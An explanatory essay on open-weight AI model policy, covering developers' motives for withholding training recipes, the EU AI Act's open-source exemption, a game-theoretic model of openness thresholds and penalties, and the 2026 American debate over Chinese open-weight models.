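Alibaba, Moonshot and Meta publish weights but keep most of their pretraining recipes secret. If they were mainly worried about misuse, they would do the reverse, since a criminal can use finished weights immediately but would need millions of dollars to use a recipe. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also requires large hosts to get permission, which protects Moonshot's income but doesn't improve safety, since small hosts are probably less careful and can serve the model to anyone.

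Meta's extra safety training is harder to explain commercially, because it cost money and added nothing that customers would pay for. However, Meta has billions of users and a reputation to protect.

The evidence often doesn't show whether closed developers are motivated by safety or revenue. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States. A company with that fear would keep its recipes secret and try to stop distillation, but so would a company that only wanted to protect its revenue. Mishcon de Reya argues that Amodei's concern is not a safety argument, because it is about which states have the technology rather than whether the technology is dangerous.

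Old models offer a better test of whether developers withhold weights to prevent misuse. Once free models match a closed model, publishing its weights adds almost no risk, so misuse no longer explains why the owner keeps it private. Most closed developers still keep their retired models private, though xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, about a year after launching Grok 2. The commercial reason for keeping old weights private is also weak, but they could still reveal something about the owner's methods or contain memorised text that invites a copyright claim.

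### What the EU's AI Act exempts

Law can make openness worthwhile even for a developer that sells no cloud services or chips. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to firms that build on their models. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.

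Under the EU AI Act, a free and open-source model is exempt from both documentation duties, and its developer does not have to appoint a representative in the EU if based elsewhere. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer can keep the training data and code secret, so the Act requires much less than the Open Source Initiative does.

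The licence condition is more demanding. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidance, a developer loses the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or restricts companies above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's revenue threshold and Muse Spark Open's limited commercial terms would probably disqualify them, while GLM-5.2's MIT licence would not. A developer can keep the exemption while selling optional services, but not while charging large hosts for a licence.

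Moonshot and Meta may have had no exemption to give up, because the Act denies it to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. That number is commonly estimated as six times the parameters used per token, times the number of training tokens. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters per token, so by this estimate it would cross the threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens.

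The developer of such a model must provide full documentation whether or not it publishes the weights. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. The exemption therefore rewards openness only for less capable models, where the commercial cost of release is usually lower.

Developers that publish their weights must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Under the Commission's template for the summary, they must name large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and describe licensed and user data in general terms. They do not have to list individual works or disclose their filters or data mixture. Copyright owners can therefore learn something about the sources without competitors learning much about how the developer prepared the data.

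These summaries vary in usefulness. In July 2026 the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin assessed Meta's summary for Muse Spark, a closed model. In the part on the document itself, the lab gave Meta 72 out of 100 for transparency but 48 for usefulness (AIAL, *Muse Spark*, 2026). Even so, the law made Meta disclose something about a component that it had stopped describing in detail, starting with Llama 2.

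An exemption can also attract developers that care more about its benefits than about openness. Haese and Peukert warn of "tactical openness", in which firms release code to deflect liability or forestall scrutiny. They want regulators to look at who controls an open project as well as what it publishes.

### How a threshold and a penalty change the game

Qiu and colleagues add a regulator to the fine-tuning game described earlier to study how it should define "open". The regulator sets an openness threshold, θ, and a penalty, p, for any model below it. The penalty represents legal duties that don't apply to open models. Unlike the requirement behind the openness trap, this rule lets a developer stay closed if it accepts the penalty.

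The developer starts with a model of quality q₀. It bargains with a specialist over s, the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, and then chooses an openness, ω, between 0 and 1. The specialist raises the quality to

q₁ = q₀ + ω(1 − s(1 − ω) − cω)/2

where c is the cost of running the model. When ω is close to zero, the specialist can hardly improve the model at all. Greater openness makes improvement cheaper, but the developer loses revenue and gets only a small gain in reputation in return. It also has to pay for preparing the release, and this cost rises with q₀.

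Qiu and colleagues set the running cost at 0.01 and the gain in reputation at 0.1 per unit of quality. With those numbers, their equations give these results for a weak model and a strong one:

| Initial quality | Threshold and penalty | Openness | Final quality | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | Almost 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
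| 1 | None | Almost 0 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.3 | Almost 0 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

With the weak model, both firms gain from the rule. The specialist is willing to offer the developer a larger share in return for a more open model. But without a penalty, the developer would take the larger share and keep the model closed, so the specialist does not offer it. A penalty of 0.03 is enough to make the developer open the model.

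Closed revenue is much higher with the strong model. A penalty of 0.3 does not persuade the developer to open the model further, and the specialist bears half of the penalty through the bargain, so both firms are worse off. A penalty of 0.9 does lead the developer to open the model, but the specialist gains far less than the developer loses. If the regulator demanded complete openness with a penalty above 1, the developer would withdraw the model.

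Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators should adjust both numbers as models improve. They also give a formula for the penalty at which a developer switches:

p = θ(s + q₀/q₁ − ε − c)q₁

Here ε is the gain in reputation. The formula includes the specialist's improvements even when the model stays closed and the specialist cannot make them, so the penalty it gives is too high. For the weak model it gives 0.13, while comparing the developer's payoffs directly gives 0.02.

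Under the AI Act, the equivalent of p is the cost of the documentation. For a flagship model, this cost is small compared with the revenue from keeping the model closed, so the exemption alone is unlikely to persuade a leading developer to publish its weights. The exemption could matter more to a small developer whose model earns little.

The game leaves out competition between developers and income from a cloud business, which could make openness attractive even without any rule. It also leaves out safety. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator must consider the greater risks of more capable models, which are also the models that require the largest penalties in the game.

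### The American debate of 2026

The EU offers developers a reason to publish, while American officials considered restricting models that were already public. In 2025 a government committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying them without a licence. The Trump administration then held back to avoid raising tensions with China, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

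The launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the idea. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, which could strengthen the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Trump adviser David Sacks and other critics had warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

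On 24 July, 77 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open-weight models. CEPA's *AI Confusion* reports that nearly 200 start-ups also wrote to the administration, saying that smaller developers depend on Chinese models because they cannot afford the leading closed ones.

The non-core argument predicts the support of Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, since none of them depends on selling models. It predicts OpenAI's signature less well, but OpenAI gave up little by signing, because the letter did not oblige anyone to publish a model.

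Anthropic did not sign the letter. In his statement three days later, Amodei agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but disputed the letter's claims about safety. He also opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese models. He argued that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without preventing misuse.

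Amodei's opposition to a ban on foreign open models is some evidence that Anthropic's position is not purely commercial, since the company would probably have gained customers from one. But the measures he did support, tighter chip controls and action against distillation, would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Zuckerberg likewise opposed restrictions on foreign open models, although those models compete directly with Meta's.

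Others proposed requiring models to pass safety tests to enter the American market. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends such tests for every model, Chinese or American. The tests could keep an unsafe model out of American products but could not remove copies of it from the internet.

The US government has not banned Chinese open-weight models. Its AI framework relies on voluntary cooperation and leaves open models out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In mid-October, Zhou found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) that Washington had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation and was relying instead on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases.

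In November the Commerce Department introduced rules on the computing that Chinese developers rent abroad. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that foreign data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify their users. Chip sales to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, face additional licensing requirements.

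The rule does not restrict published weights, but it could affect how many models Chinese developers release. If they can rent fewer chips, they will find it harder to train new models. But, as with the earlier export controls, a shortage of chips also means they lose less by giving away the models they do train.
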